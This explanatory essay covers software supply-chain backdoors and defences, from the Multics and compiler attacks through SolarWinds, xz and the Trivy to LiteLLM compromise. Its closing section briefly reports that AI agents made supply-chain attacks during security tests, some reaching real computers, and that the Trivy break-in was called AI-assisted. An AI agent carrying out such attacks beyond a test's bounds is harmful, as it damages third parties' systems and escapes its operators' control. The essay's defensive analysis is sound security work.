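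The two officers had already put a backdoor into one routine when they learned that programmers were about to recompile it, so they put one in a different routine just before the next version came out. This backdoor responded only to a 72-bit password, so that no ordinary user would trigger it by accident. Staff regularly checked the modification dates of system files for unauthorised changes, so the officers reset the dates. They told Honeywell about the backdoor in spring 1973, and the company recompiled the routine so that customers would not receive the backdoor.

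Another backdoor did reach customers. Karger and Schell's 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, explains that they had put it into the development system for the computer's next model. It was harmless, although changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell distributed it, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had arrived on the Pentagon's machine.

The 1974 report contained a hint about this, in two lines about a change that "could have included a trap door" and had gone to every customer with the new model. Nobody found the backdoor until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during General Motors' security audit of its own Multics system. Honeywell had known since 1973 that outsiders could plant a backdoor in its product, but it evidently had no check that would find the next one.

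As a precaution, the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system itself. Recompiling removes a backdoor that exists only in the binary, but as the 1974 report pointed out, it fails if the attacker has also changed the source code or corrupted the compiler. The Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* later required makers of systems in its highest class to build new versions from source, using a compiler kept under strict control. Such control protects a clean compiler from tampering but cannot show that it was clean to begin with.

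The compiler backdoor was a listed danger for buyers of those systems, but they had no complete way to check for it until Spencer and Wheeler worked out how to compare compilers. Most other people did not account for it, and they had some reason not to, since for a long time no practical test was available.

### Attacks in the news before 2020

An attack of this kind had already happened by 2002. Karger and Schell cite a warning from August of that year that someone had replaced the source archives of OpenSSH on the project's download server with altered copies. When a user compiled one, it opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands. OpenSSH is the login program that the xz attacker would target 22 years later. The project replaced the files within a day or two, and anyone who checked the release's signature would have noticed the problem.

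Later attackers tampered with files before the maker signed them, or used the maker's own update system. In 2017 intruders added a backdoor to updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. That June they used the backdoor to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data at firms around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

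The attack on CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up Windows computers, followed a few months later. Intruders got into its maker, Piriform, and the version released in August 2017 had both a backdoor and a valid signature. About two million people installed it, but the intruders sent a further program to only about 40 of their computers, at large technology and telecommunications companies.

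The CCleaner attack is the closest precedent for SolarWinds. In both, malicious software with a genuine signature reached a huge number of recipients, of whom the attackers targeted only a few. The ShadowHammer attack, which the security firm Kaspersky disclosed in March 2019, followed much the same pattern. The attackers corrupted the update tool of the computer maker ASUS, signed their version with the company's certificates, and programmed it to target about 600 machines.

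By October 2019, when intruders first tried to insert code into Orion, anyone who followed security news could have known that a signed update from a reputable company might contain a spy's backdoor. SolarWinds could not have learned from those reports which file the intruders would swap, but the reports gave every software maker a reason to examine its own build machines.

### Was xz the first serious attack on open-source software?

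Cox suggests in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that, as far as anyone knows, no popular open-source project had suffered a "serious" attack of this kind before xz. The best counterexample is event-stream, a small JavaScript library that developers downloaded about two million times a week in 2018.

Dominic Tarr, the author of the JavaScript package event-stream, no longer used it and handed it over to a stranger who offered to look after it. The new maintainer soon added a dependency. A later version of that dependency contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of Copay, a wallet program, and Copay's developers unknowingly included it in their releases. The malicious code was in the package that developers downloaded but not in the public repository. A programmer traced it in November 2018 after seeing a puzzling warning message.

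So more than five years before xz, another attack had already involved a tired maintainer, a helpful stranger and a published package that differed from the repository. The 2002 attack on OpenSSH also targeted widely used open-source software, and its malicious code ran during the build, as Jia Tan's script did.

Cox's description is wrong if "serious" means that harmful code got into a widely used project and reached its users, but it is easier to defend if he meant the damage an attack could have done. The event-stream attacker wanted to steal from some bitcoin wallets, and the false copies of OpenSSH were online only briefly. Jia Tan's backdoor would have given its owner full control of servers all over the world if it had reached the stable versions of Debian and Fedora. By that measure, xz was the first known attack of its size, although there had been others of the same kind. Cox also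 words his claim cautiously, which allows for earlier cases.

Most users of open-source software had therefore left malicious maintainers out of their threat models. SLSA listed the threat but had no control that could directly stop it. The specific route, however, may have been unforeseen, since nobody seems to have described attacking OpenSSH from a compression library through systemd before Jia Tan did it.

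### What federal agencies had on paper

The US government recognised supply-chain risk years before the SolarWinds attack. NIST, the standards institute, published guidance on it in 2015, and from 2016 the White House budget office required agencies to manage it. According to Federal News Network's *Three agencies fall short in assessing IT supply chain risks* (2012), GAO, the government's auditor, had already found that the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Justice had not done enough to review the risks to their own systems. Eight years later, the Justice Department noticed Orion's odd traffic but did not recognise what it meant.

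GAO then checked 23 civilian agencies against seven basic practices taken from NIST's guidance. Its public report, *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, came out on 15 December 2020, two days after FireEye disclosed the SolarWinds attack. GAO had issued a restricted version on 27 October, so hindsight about SolarWinds cannot have shaped the findings.

| Practice | Agencies fully following it | Partly | Not at all |
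|---|---|---|---|
| Put senior officials in charge of supply-chain risk | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Write an agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Identify and record the agency's supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Assess the risks across the whole agency | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review suppliers before buying from them | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Write requirements for suppliers into contracts | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Detect counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

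No agency had all seven, and 14 had none. Agencies most often cited a lack of federal guidance, and several said they were waiting for instructions from a new council on procurement security. GAO did not accept this explanation, because NIST's guidance had been available for five years. It made 145 recommendations. Seventeen agencies agreed with everything it recommended to them, and one disagreed with everything.

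This is the clearest case of a danger that people had listed but not checked for. But the counts don't show that better-organised agencies would have escaped. The auditors looked at whether an agency had procedures for detecting compromised products, which is a much easier test than whether those procedures would have worked on Orion. FireEye found SUNBURST only by decompiling the product, and the three agencies with detection procedures probably didn't decompile every update they installed. Reviewing suppliers might have helped more, if it had prompted questions about how SolarWinds protected its build system. GAO's description of such a review includes how the supplier designs, develops and tests its products.

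GAO was still urging agencies to act on its recommendations when it testified to Congress in May 2021 (*Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*).

### What SolarWinds knew

The SEC alleged in its lawsuit that a SolarWinds engineer warned colleagues in 2018 about a weakness in how staff connected to the network remotely. He wrote, in effect, that someone who exploited it could do almost anything before the company noticed. According to the SEC, the intruders entered through this weakness in January 2019.

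If this is accurate, an employee foresaw the route the intruders used to enter the network, and the company did not close it in time. The warning was about remote access, though, and did not mention the build system. Brown, as the SEC quotes him, did not consider tampering with Orion itself when the Justice Department reported strange traffic in 2020. This suggests that the company had left such an attack out of its threat model, although CCleaner had provided an example of one three years earlier. Nobody outside SolarWinds has seen a written threat model from the company, so somebody there may have listed the danger.

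The lawsuit did not settle any of this. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024) summarises Judge Paul Engelmayer's ruling of 18 July 2024. He rejected the claims that the company's securities filings were false and that its procedures for disclosing the attack had failed. He also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of "internal accounting controls". The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which the SEC said described its security as much better than it was.

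At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Engelmayer therefore ruled only that the SEC could try to prove that the website had misled investors, not that it had. The case was never about whether SolarWinds should have expected someone to tamper with its builds.

The case ended before the SEC had to prove it. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle, and on 20 November they filed a *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (SEC, 2025). The stipulation dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct. Neither side paid the other's costs, and SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claims against the SEC over the case. (The document gets two dates wrong. The SEC first sued on 30 October 2023, not 20 October, and the ruling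 was in 2024, not 2025.) NYU Law's *Defendant Name*, a database entry on Brown, records that the court approved the request.

The SEC said that it was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. It did not say whether the allegations were true. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the document does not address what may have changed. The internal messages and testimony the SEC quoted are still useful evidence, but no court has tested the SEC's reading of them.

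### Neglect or hindsight?

The work of Karger and Schell is the strongest evidence that people foresaw these attacks but neglected the warning. They described the danger, carried out a harmless version of the attack on a real manufacturer, and published what it cost. They also proposed a remedy, rebuilding Multics around a small core of code that people could verify. Work on this began and was cheap by Defense Department standards, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to it and to the rest of its computer security research. Other teams later showed that the approach was feasible by building systems on the same principle, but the large software companies mostly ignored them.

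In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell were especially annoyed that organisations still judged a system safe because hired hackers had failed to break into it. They wrote that such a test is "utterly useless" against malicious software that responds only to a secret key. Jia Tan's backdoor also responded only to a secret key.

Karger and Schell offered four possible explanations for why people accepted systems weaker than Multics. Perhaps the new systems were more secure than they believed, attackers were less capable or less motivated, the information was less valuable, or people were unwilling or unable to see the need for something better. SolarWinds makes the second and third explanations hard to believe, at least for government networks. A foreign intelligence service spent more than a year on the operation, and its victims included nine federal agencies.

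One reply is that all of this looks obvious only because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. Engelmayer similarly said in his ruling that the SEC's claims about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack relied on hindsight and speculation.

A report from 1974 and an audit from October 2020 were written before the event, so hindsight bias can't explain them away, but it can affect which old warnings people remember. In September 2019, according to GAO, the government's cybersecurity agency counted about 180 different supply-chain threats to federal agencies. Almost any attack will match something on a list that long, and an official who read it in 2019 could not have known which threat to worry about first. The 1974 report is better evidence than the list because Karger and Schell picked out a few places to attack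 and showed that an attack on one of them worked.

A more modest position is that defenders could have foreseen this kind of attack but not the route it took. Oliver Tavakoli came close to this view when he defended SolarWinds by arguing that two odd reports among hundreds were easy to miss. The best argument for it in the xz case comes from Przymus and Durieux, who found Jia Tan's conduct hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic newcomer's even in hindsight.

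Knowing that a maintainer might be malicious does little to help. Suppose a Linux distribution relies on 20,000 maintainers, one of whom is an attacker, and has a screening method that always catches attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of honest people. It would flag about 200 honest volunteers along with the attacker, and each would have to prove their innocence to keep contributing. Real screening would be much less accurate.

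This is a good defence of Collin, and of Debian and Fedora for trusting him, but a weaker one of SolarWinds. The company had one flagship product and knew which machines built it, so it only had to consider what would happen if someone got into those machines, rather than search thousands of strangers for a suspect. The 1974 report and the CCleaner attack had both given it reason to consider this.

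Karger and Schell report that software companies said the market would not pay for high security, while customers said that nobody had offered them a mainstream product that had it. Both may have been telling the truth. Customers usually can't tell a program that is free of backdoors from one that only seems to be, so a company that spends more on securing its build system has to charge more for a benefit it can't easily show them. Until an attack becomes public, ignoring the danger is cheaper for the company, and most of the harm falls on its customers.

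The argument from cost applies differently to xz, which had no vendor and no price. Collin had no budget, so he could hardly have left out an expensive safeguard to save money. The organisations that could have paid for a second trusted maintainer, or for someone to examine the releases, used xz for free, and many of them probably did not know that they depended on it.

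## Which defences would have stopped which attack?

None of the commonly recommended defences would have stopped every attack described so far, and several would have made no difference to most of them. The attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, is a more ordinary case for comparison. In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload corrupted versions that had never been in the library's repository. These versions were online for only a few hours.

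### Rebuilding a program to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Few users will ever check this themselves, but volunteers can rebuild each package on their own machines and compare the result with the file that the distribution offers. If a program like SUNSPOT swaps a source file on the official build machine, the volunteers' result will not match the distribution's file.

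Most mismatches have harmless causes. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026), a Debian developer who has worked on the problem since 2014, names timestamps as the main one but adds that there might be backdoors among the rest. As long as a tenth of all packages fail for harmless reasons, nobody will investigate every failure, so the check becomes much more useful as the failure rate approaches zero.

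Debian is now fairly close. In May 2026, by Levsen's figures, volunteers could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in the next release and 95.6% in the current one. The figure for the current release's security updates was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages accounted for the shortfall. That month Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that cannot be reproduced, and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible, would no longer move into the testing version. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and Debian (2026) allows exceptions on request. The share is lower elsewhere. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, reported in June that two thirds of the apps in IzzyOnDroid, an Android app repository, were reproducible.

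Reproducible builds still require trust in the source code and the compiler. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that if all the rebuilders run the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same malicious file and agree that it is correct. Diverse double-compiling and small readable seeds are meant to address this risk.

### The poisoned release archive

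Reproducible builds would not have helped with xz. Debian built its package from the release archive that Jia Tan had made by hand, and anyone who rebuilt it from that archive would have produced the same backdoored package.

Lins and colleagues made this point within weeks of the disclosure, in what they call a preliminary analysis of possible defences. They suggest that distributions build from the repository instead, or that projects generate their archives automatically, with steps anyone can read. Few distributions worked that way. Of roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates from the repository, and the researchers could not tell where the code for 9 others had come from.

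Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building a program from both its release archive and its repository, then comparing the results. For xz, the two builds should give the same library if the extra files in the archive are harmless. He explains that rejecting every archive that differs from its repository fails in practice because honest archives often contain extra files too.

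Malka, who helps to develop the NixOS distribution, tried this on the backdoored version. The two libraries were identical because the backdoor checked where it was running and did not activate on NixOS. They differed, at 258 kilobytes against 210, only after he set a variable that made the build look like one for an RPM package. He concedes that his title is "a little bit catchy". The experiment still supports the method for Debian and Fedora, where the backdoor did activate. A distribution has to run the comparison under the same conditions in which it builds its packages.

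The method also requires packages that build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the core of NixOS as it stood on 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time. In 12 of the 17 rebuilds, one or two other core packages were not reproducible, and for years these included the compiler GCC.

According to longform.social, Lucas Nussbaum has since announced a related check for Debian. The service, Debaudit, tests whether Debian's source packages are faithful, a step that comes before rebuilding them. Whether it would catch an attack like xz depends on what it compares the packages with. Debian's xz package was faithful to Jia Tan's archive, so a comparison with that archive would not have exposed the attack.

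Another approach is to limit what a build can do. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes running the phases of a build in a sandbox that isolates them from each other, and argues that this would have kept the malicious object file out of liblzma even if the build had used the poisoned archive.

Building from the repository still requires trusting the maintainers and the company that hosts it. Jia Tan could have put the altered file in the repository, and perhaps nobody would have read it there either. But it would have been in public, with a record of who added it and when.

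### Records of how a file was made

A user can check a file's provenance, a signed statement of how somebody else made it, instead of rebuilding the file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* describes the SLSA format for this statement, which names the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. A related system, in-toto, covers the whole supply chain. The project says in advance who is responsible for each step, each responsible party signs their own step, and a verifier checks that the steps form an unbroken chain.

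These records stop an attacker who has stolen a password and uploads a file from somewhere else, because the file arrives without the right statement. They do much less against an attacker inside the build service, whose output gets a genuine statement.

Sigstore makes signing easier by getting rid of long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account and gets a key that works only briefly. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log, a public list in which nobody can change or delete an entry without being noticed. The log does not block anything, but an honest maintainer who watches it will see a release she did not make.

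Lins and colleagues would combine the log with rebuilding. Each entry would contain the hash of the published file and the exact version of the source it came from, and a verifier would rebuild the file from that source and compare the hashes. If projects had been required to log their archives this way, Jia Tan would have had to name a version of the repository that could not have produced the backdoored archive.

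A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a product. It would not have stopped any of these backdoors, since a list that includes "xz 5.6.0" is correct whether or not that version contains a backdoor. After a backdoor is disclosed, an SBOM helps an administrator with thousands of machines work out which ones to disconnect.

npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, began accepting provenance in 2023 and 2024 respectively, and both made it optional. PyPI's review of 2025 counted it on 17% of that year's uploads. The share of users who check it must be lower still, because the standard Python installer did not do so by default.

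### A second reader

Under two-person review, nobody can change the source code or publish a release without another person's approval. Hosting sites such as GitHub can enforce this. It would have made the xz backdoor harder for Jia Tan to release. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lasse Collin was taking a break from the internet when the backdoor went in, so the release would have had to wait for approval from him or from a second false maintainer. The operation already had other false identities, and one of them, Hans Jansen, had contributed code.

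Reviewers also couldn't read the xz payload directly, because it was in compressed test files. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves.

Weak review is common in the projects that Linux depends on most. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored 66 high-priority Debian packages for exposure to an attack like the one on xz. The most widespread weakness was in "community quality", which covers how many people take part, whether anyone reviews changes, and how hard it is to become a maintainer. Many of these projects may not have a second person who could review changes.

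Projects could also verify their maintainers' identities. Debian already requires its package maintainers to meet others in person and show identification, and Lins and colleagues suggest that the EU's digital identity scheme could allow this to be done remotely. They also note that attackers can steal identities or bribe or threaten the real holders, and that developers of privacy tools may be in danger if their names become public. An attack like xz poses a bigger problem if a government was behind it, because governments can issue genuine documents to their own agents.

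Software can do some of the checking. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs a new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which services each run requests from the operating system. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce for the same input. On average, Lily caught 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. It would probably have prevented the PHP attack and two older attacks on file-transfer servers.

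Kokkonis and colleagues do not claim this for xz, and there are reasons to doubt it. The backdoor obeyed only commands signed with the attacker's key, and no generator of random inputs will ever produce one. Whatever the backdoor did at every start would have counted as the new version's normal behaviour. Jia Tan could also have interfered with Lily if it ran only in the project's own tests. But Kokkonis and colleagues also propose that distributions such as Debian use Lily to vet each new release before accepting it, and Jia Tan did not control those checks.

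*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on xz itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, summarised the differences between a clean liblzma and the backdoored one, then assessed whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the changes as malicious whichever model had written the summary. GPT-5 mini flagged them when given GPT-5's summary but not when given its own. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the backdoor had been widely known for more than a year and the models' training data may have included information about it.

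All these methods try to keep the backdoor out. Lins and colleagues also discuss limiting the damage once it is in, by running each library in its own sandboxed process, as Android has done with its media software since a serious flaw there. A compression library in a separate process could not have replaced a function in sshd's memory. Lins and colleagues think the loss of speed is manageable and the main obstacle is that developers have to design each separation by hand.

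### Pinning and waiting

A project that pins its dependencies lists the exact version of each one, usually with its hash, and gets only that file until somebody changes the entry. Pinning would have stopped the tampered OpenSSH archives of 2002, because their hashes did not match those of the genuine files. It does not help when the version a project chooses to pin already contains a backdoor, and the project then keeps getting that version until somebody changes the pin.

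Delayed adoption means refusing any release less than, say, two weeks old, in the hope that somebody else finds the problem first. It works well against attacks that last only hours, such as the one on LiteLLM. The wait would have had to be longer than 34 days to avoid the xz backdoor, and about nine months to avoid the SolarWinds one. Users of Debian's stable version were in effect waiting far longer than 34 days, and they escaped the xz backdoor.

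Waiting to install updates has two drawbacks. The first is that known flaws stay open longer. In 2021, researchers disclosed an accidental flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and criminals began exploiting it almost immediately. A user who waits two weeks to install the fix for such a flaw is exposed for those two weeks. The second is that waiting relies on other people to take the risk of running new versions early. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running Debian's development version. If everybody had waited a month, he would probably have found it a month later.

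### Eight defences against four attacks

In the table, "stops" means the defence, used properly, would have kept the corrupted component out. "Exposes" means it would have left a discrepancy for somebody to notice and act on.

| Defence | Thompson's compiler | SolarWinds | xz utils | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds with independent rebuilders | depends | exposes | no effect | exposes |
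| Signed provenance, checked at installation | no effect | depends | depends | stops |
| Transparency log | no effect | no effect | no effect | exposes |
| List of components (SBOM) | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Two-person review of source changes | no effect | no effect | depends | no effect |
| Building from the repository | no effect | no effect | stops | stops |
| Pinned versions | depends | depends | depends | stops |
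| Waiting two weeks before adopting a release | no effect | no effect | no effect | stops |

Rebuilding helps against Thompson's compiler only if the rebuilders' compiler does not descend from his. Provenance records would not have exposed the backdoor, because they would have correctly shown that the official compiler had compiled the official source.

The SolarWinds entry for rebuilding assumes that somebody had the source code. Customers did not, so SolarWinds would have had to rebuild the software itself or give the code to an outsider. The entry for provenance depends on whether the build machine started each build from a clean copy, which would have removed SUNSPOT between builds. On the machine SolarWinds actually had, SUNSPOT stayed installed. The provenance statement would still have been genuine, and the update would have passed.

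Provenance would have stopped the xz attack only if distributions had required an automated service to build each release archive from the repository, a condition Jia Tan's handmade archive could not have met. The "stops" rating for building from the repository applies only to the attack as Jia Tan carried it out, because Jia Tan would have looked for another route if that one had been closed.

The defences look most effective in the LiteLLM column because the attackers there were outsiders who relied on stolen credentials, and most of these defences are designed for that case. But provenance would have worked only if the user's installer rejected packages without it, and pinning only if nobody updated their pins during those few hours.

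Combining defences works much better than using any single one. If several groups rebuilt a program from its repository, using compilers of different origin, and compared their results with the published file, they would expose all four attacks. They would not expose a backdoor in plain view in the repository, which a reviewer would still have to recognise.

### The rules in late 2026

In May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds disclosure, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told federal agencies to buy only software developed in secure ways. From 2022 the White House budget office required suppliers to assess themselves and confirm, on a standard form, that they followed practices set out by NIST. In January 2025 a second order from Biden would have made them submit evidence for CISA to check, but President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, before it took effect.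 In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement for the form. Each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers, and may still use the form or request a list of components.

It is hard to say how much protection was lost. SolarWinds had a document similar to the form, the Security Statement on its website, which the SEC said greatly overstated the company's security. A supplier can also fill in the form honestly without knowing that an intruder is on its build machine.

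The European Union has moved in the other direction with its Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product or a severe incident affecting its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027, including the duty to list at least a product's direct dependencies. For a product built around sshd, that minimum would leave out xz, because sshd depended on liblzma only through libsystemd.

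The reporting duty might have helped with SolarWinds. In 2020 two customers reported the same strange symptom to the company, which told the second that it had seen nothing like it. Authorities who received both reports could have compared them. However, the reporting deadline runs only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and SolarWinds had scored both incidents at 0. Collin would have had few duties under the Act, since it largely exempts volunteers who do not sell their software. Companies that put such software in their products must take care in choosing it, but the Act does not require them to pay for it.

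### Evidence that any of this reduces attacks

There is little research on which defences would have stopped which attack. The most thorough attempt to connect official guidance with real attacks is by Hamer and colleagues. They used 106 published reports to identify 114 techniques in the SolarWinds, Log4j and xz attacks, and matched these techniques with 73 tasks from ten sets of guidelines. To limit subjectivity, they did the matching by four methods, one of which used a language model, and kept the 235 matches that at least three methods produced.

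They calculated what share of the relevant tasks each set of guidelines includes. The US government's self-attestation form had 43% of the tasks relevant to SolarWinds and 48% of those relevant to xz. NIST's much longer guidance on supply chains had 68% and 69%. SLSA had 8% and 7%, mostly because it contains only six of the 73 tasks. Three useful tasks were missing from all ten sets of guidelines. One of them, helping to keep open-source projects sustainable, was what xz needed most.

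These percentages count tasks rather than measure protection. Role-based access control (giving people only the permissions their job requires) ranked first among the tasks, with a score of 90, because it hinders 30 techniques in three attacks. The method therefore ranks it slightly above a measure that would have exposed SUNSPOT on its own. The study compares documents with past attacks, so it can't show whether organisations that follow the guidelines suffer fewer attacks.

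Attack counts do not show whether these frameworks work either. Hamer and colleagues cite figures showing that annual detections of malicious open-source packages rose from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024, while governments and companies were adopting the frameworks. Some of the increase must come from better detection, and the total might have been higher without the frameworks. A proper test would compare similar projects with and without a given defence, but successful attacks on important projects are too rare to make that easy.

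### Does trust only move elsewhere?

One objection to every row of the table is that defenders do a lot of work only to change what the attacker has to compromise. Reproducible builds move trust from the build machine to the compiler and the source. Provenance moves it to the build service, building from the repository moves it to the hosting company, and review moves it to the reviewer.

The objection is right that something must always be trusted, but some ways of placing that trust are harder to exploit than others. To get a false package past a user who checks three independent rebuilders, an attacker has to corrupt the official build machine and all three rebuilders without being detected at any of the four. Lins and colleagues give the Tor network, which hides its users' locations, as an example of this design. A small group of people personally known to the community run its directory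 servers, and a majority of those servers must agree on which machines belong to the network, so corrupting one server gains an attacker very little.

Everything in this reply depends on the word "independent". Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of backdoors. The chance that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the checks fail independently, the last term is still 10% and the product is 1%, so 10 out of 1,000 backdoors get through. If both checks miss exactly the same backdoors, the last term is 100% and 100 get through, so the second check adds no protection.

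Real pairs of checks are usually somewhere in between. Suppose that neither check can detect 50 of the 1,000 backdoors, for instance because both examine only the repository. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950, independently, so both miss about 3 of those. About 53 get through, five times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. A third check with the same blind spot would reduce the total to just over 50, and adding more checks like it would never reduce it below 50.

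Even this is too optimistic against a deliberate attacker, because it treats the type of backdoor as random. Jia Tan knew that reviewers read the repository, and so put the crucial instructions somewhere else. An attacker who knows about the shared blind spot will use it every time, so the chance of getting through is close to 100%, however many checks there are.

So it is useful to ask what a new check has in common with the old ones. Many of the defences in the table share more than they seem to. For example, a project can keep its repository on GitHub, build its releases on GitHub's machines, sign them with a GitHub login and publish them on npm, which GitHub owns. It would appear to have four safeguards, but an intruder with enough access inside GitHub could defeat them all.

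Debian's rebuilders are in a better position, though not an ideal one. Levsen counts five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian, run on separate machines, and asks for more volunteers with the question "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Each installation is designed to repeat Debian's official build as exactly as possible, with the same versions of the same tools. An intruder on Debian's build machines would have to evade every installation, but none of them would detect a backdoor in Debian's compiler, because they all use that compiler.

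## How have AI software tools been attacked, by people and by AI agents?

In March 2026, attackers added password-stealing code to Trivy, a free security scanner. They used the stolen passwords to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. Later that year, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) made supply-chain attacks during security tests, and some of the attacks reached real computers.

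### How the attackers got into Trivy

Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner, checks software for known security flaws and for passwords accidentally left in it. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version, often through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured job in Trivy's own GitHub Actions. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces it to a setting named `pull_request_target`, which lets a stranger who proposes a change to a project start a job with access to the project's secrets. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) claims that poutine, a tool that checks automated jobs for such mistakes,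 had identified this one months earlier and that nobody had fixed it. BoostSecurity makes poutine, so it has an interest in making this claim.

The attackers stole an access token, a long password that programs use, that gave them wide powers over Trivy's repository. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials. According to the project's security advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, replacing them all took a few days, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials.

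StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) calls the February break-in the "hackerbot-claw incident", and *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) describes it as AI-assisted. Aqua Security refers only to "attackers", so AI's role is uncertain.

### A scan that also stole passwords

On 19 March the attackers first used their remaining access to change the version labels of the ready-made job that runs Trivy on GitHub. A project that uses this job normally names a version, and GitHub runs the code that the version's label points to. The attackers redirected all but one of the labels to their own code, so projects that had chosen a version years ago and changed nothing since then ran that code at their next build.

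To make the replacements look old, the attackers copied the author, date and message of each original commit. But some replacements dated 2021 were built on a commit from March 2026, and they lacked the signature that GitHub had put on the originals. An engineer who examined the history could have noticed either fault, but a build system fetches the code without checking the history.

The attackers also used one of Aqua's service accounts to start Trivy's normal release process, which published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

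The altered job was a 204-line script. Roughly the first half collected passwords and keys from the build machine's files and memory, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that misspelled Aqua Security's name. The second half ran the genuine scan, so anyone who read the output saw the usual security report on their software.

Aqua Security says it contained the attack within about three hours, but the exposure times it lists are longer. Version 0.69.4 was available for three hours and 20 minutes, and the altered job for about twelve hours. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

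The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Commission had received the corrupted Trivy through normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, and its security staff got their first alerts on 24 March. By then the attackers could copy data from the websites of as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. A criminal group later published the data, about 340 gigabytes uncompressed.

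Customers of Aqua's commercial product appear to have been unaffected. The company adds new Trivy code to that product only after a delay and a security review, and it never added version 0.69.4.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers also ran Trivy during their builds. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind the library, name three decisions that let the attackers in (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). The developers had not pinned Trivy, so their system fetched whichever version was current. They ran every step of the build in one shared environment, and they kept the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM there, including the one for PyPI.

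Trivy had to read LiteLLM's code to scan it, but it never needed the keys for publishing LiteLLM. Scanners are attractive targets because they are expected to open every file and projects run them automatically. Dholakia and Jaff's team made Trivy a much better target by leaving the publishing keys where it could read them.

On 24 March the attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

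Each stage of the attack depended on something that the victims had assumed was safe:

| Date (2026) | What the attackers used | What the victims relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | A misconfigured job in Trivy's repository | Strangers cannot give orders to the project's automation |
| 1 to 19 March | Credentials that survived the clean-up | Replacing the passwords locks an intruder out |
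| 19 March | Trivy's version labels and release process | A version label always points to the same code |
| 19 to 24 March | The Trivy scan in LiteLLM's build | A security check is safe to run beside the publishing keys |
| 24 March | LiteLLM's PyPI token | Whoever has the token is a maintainer |
| 24 March | Automatic installation of the newest version | A new release from a known project is safe |

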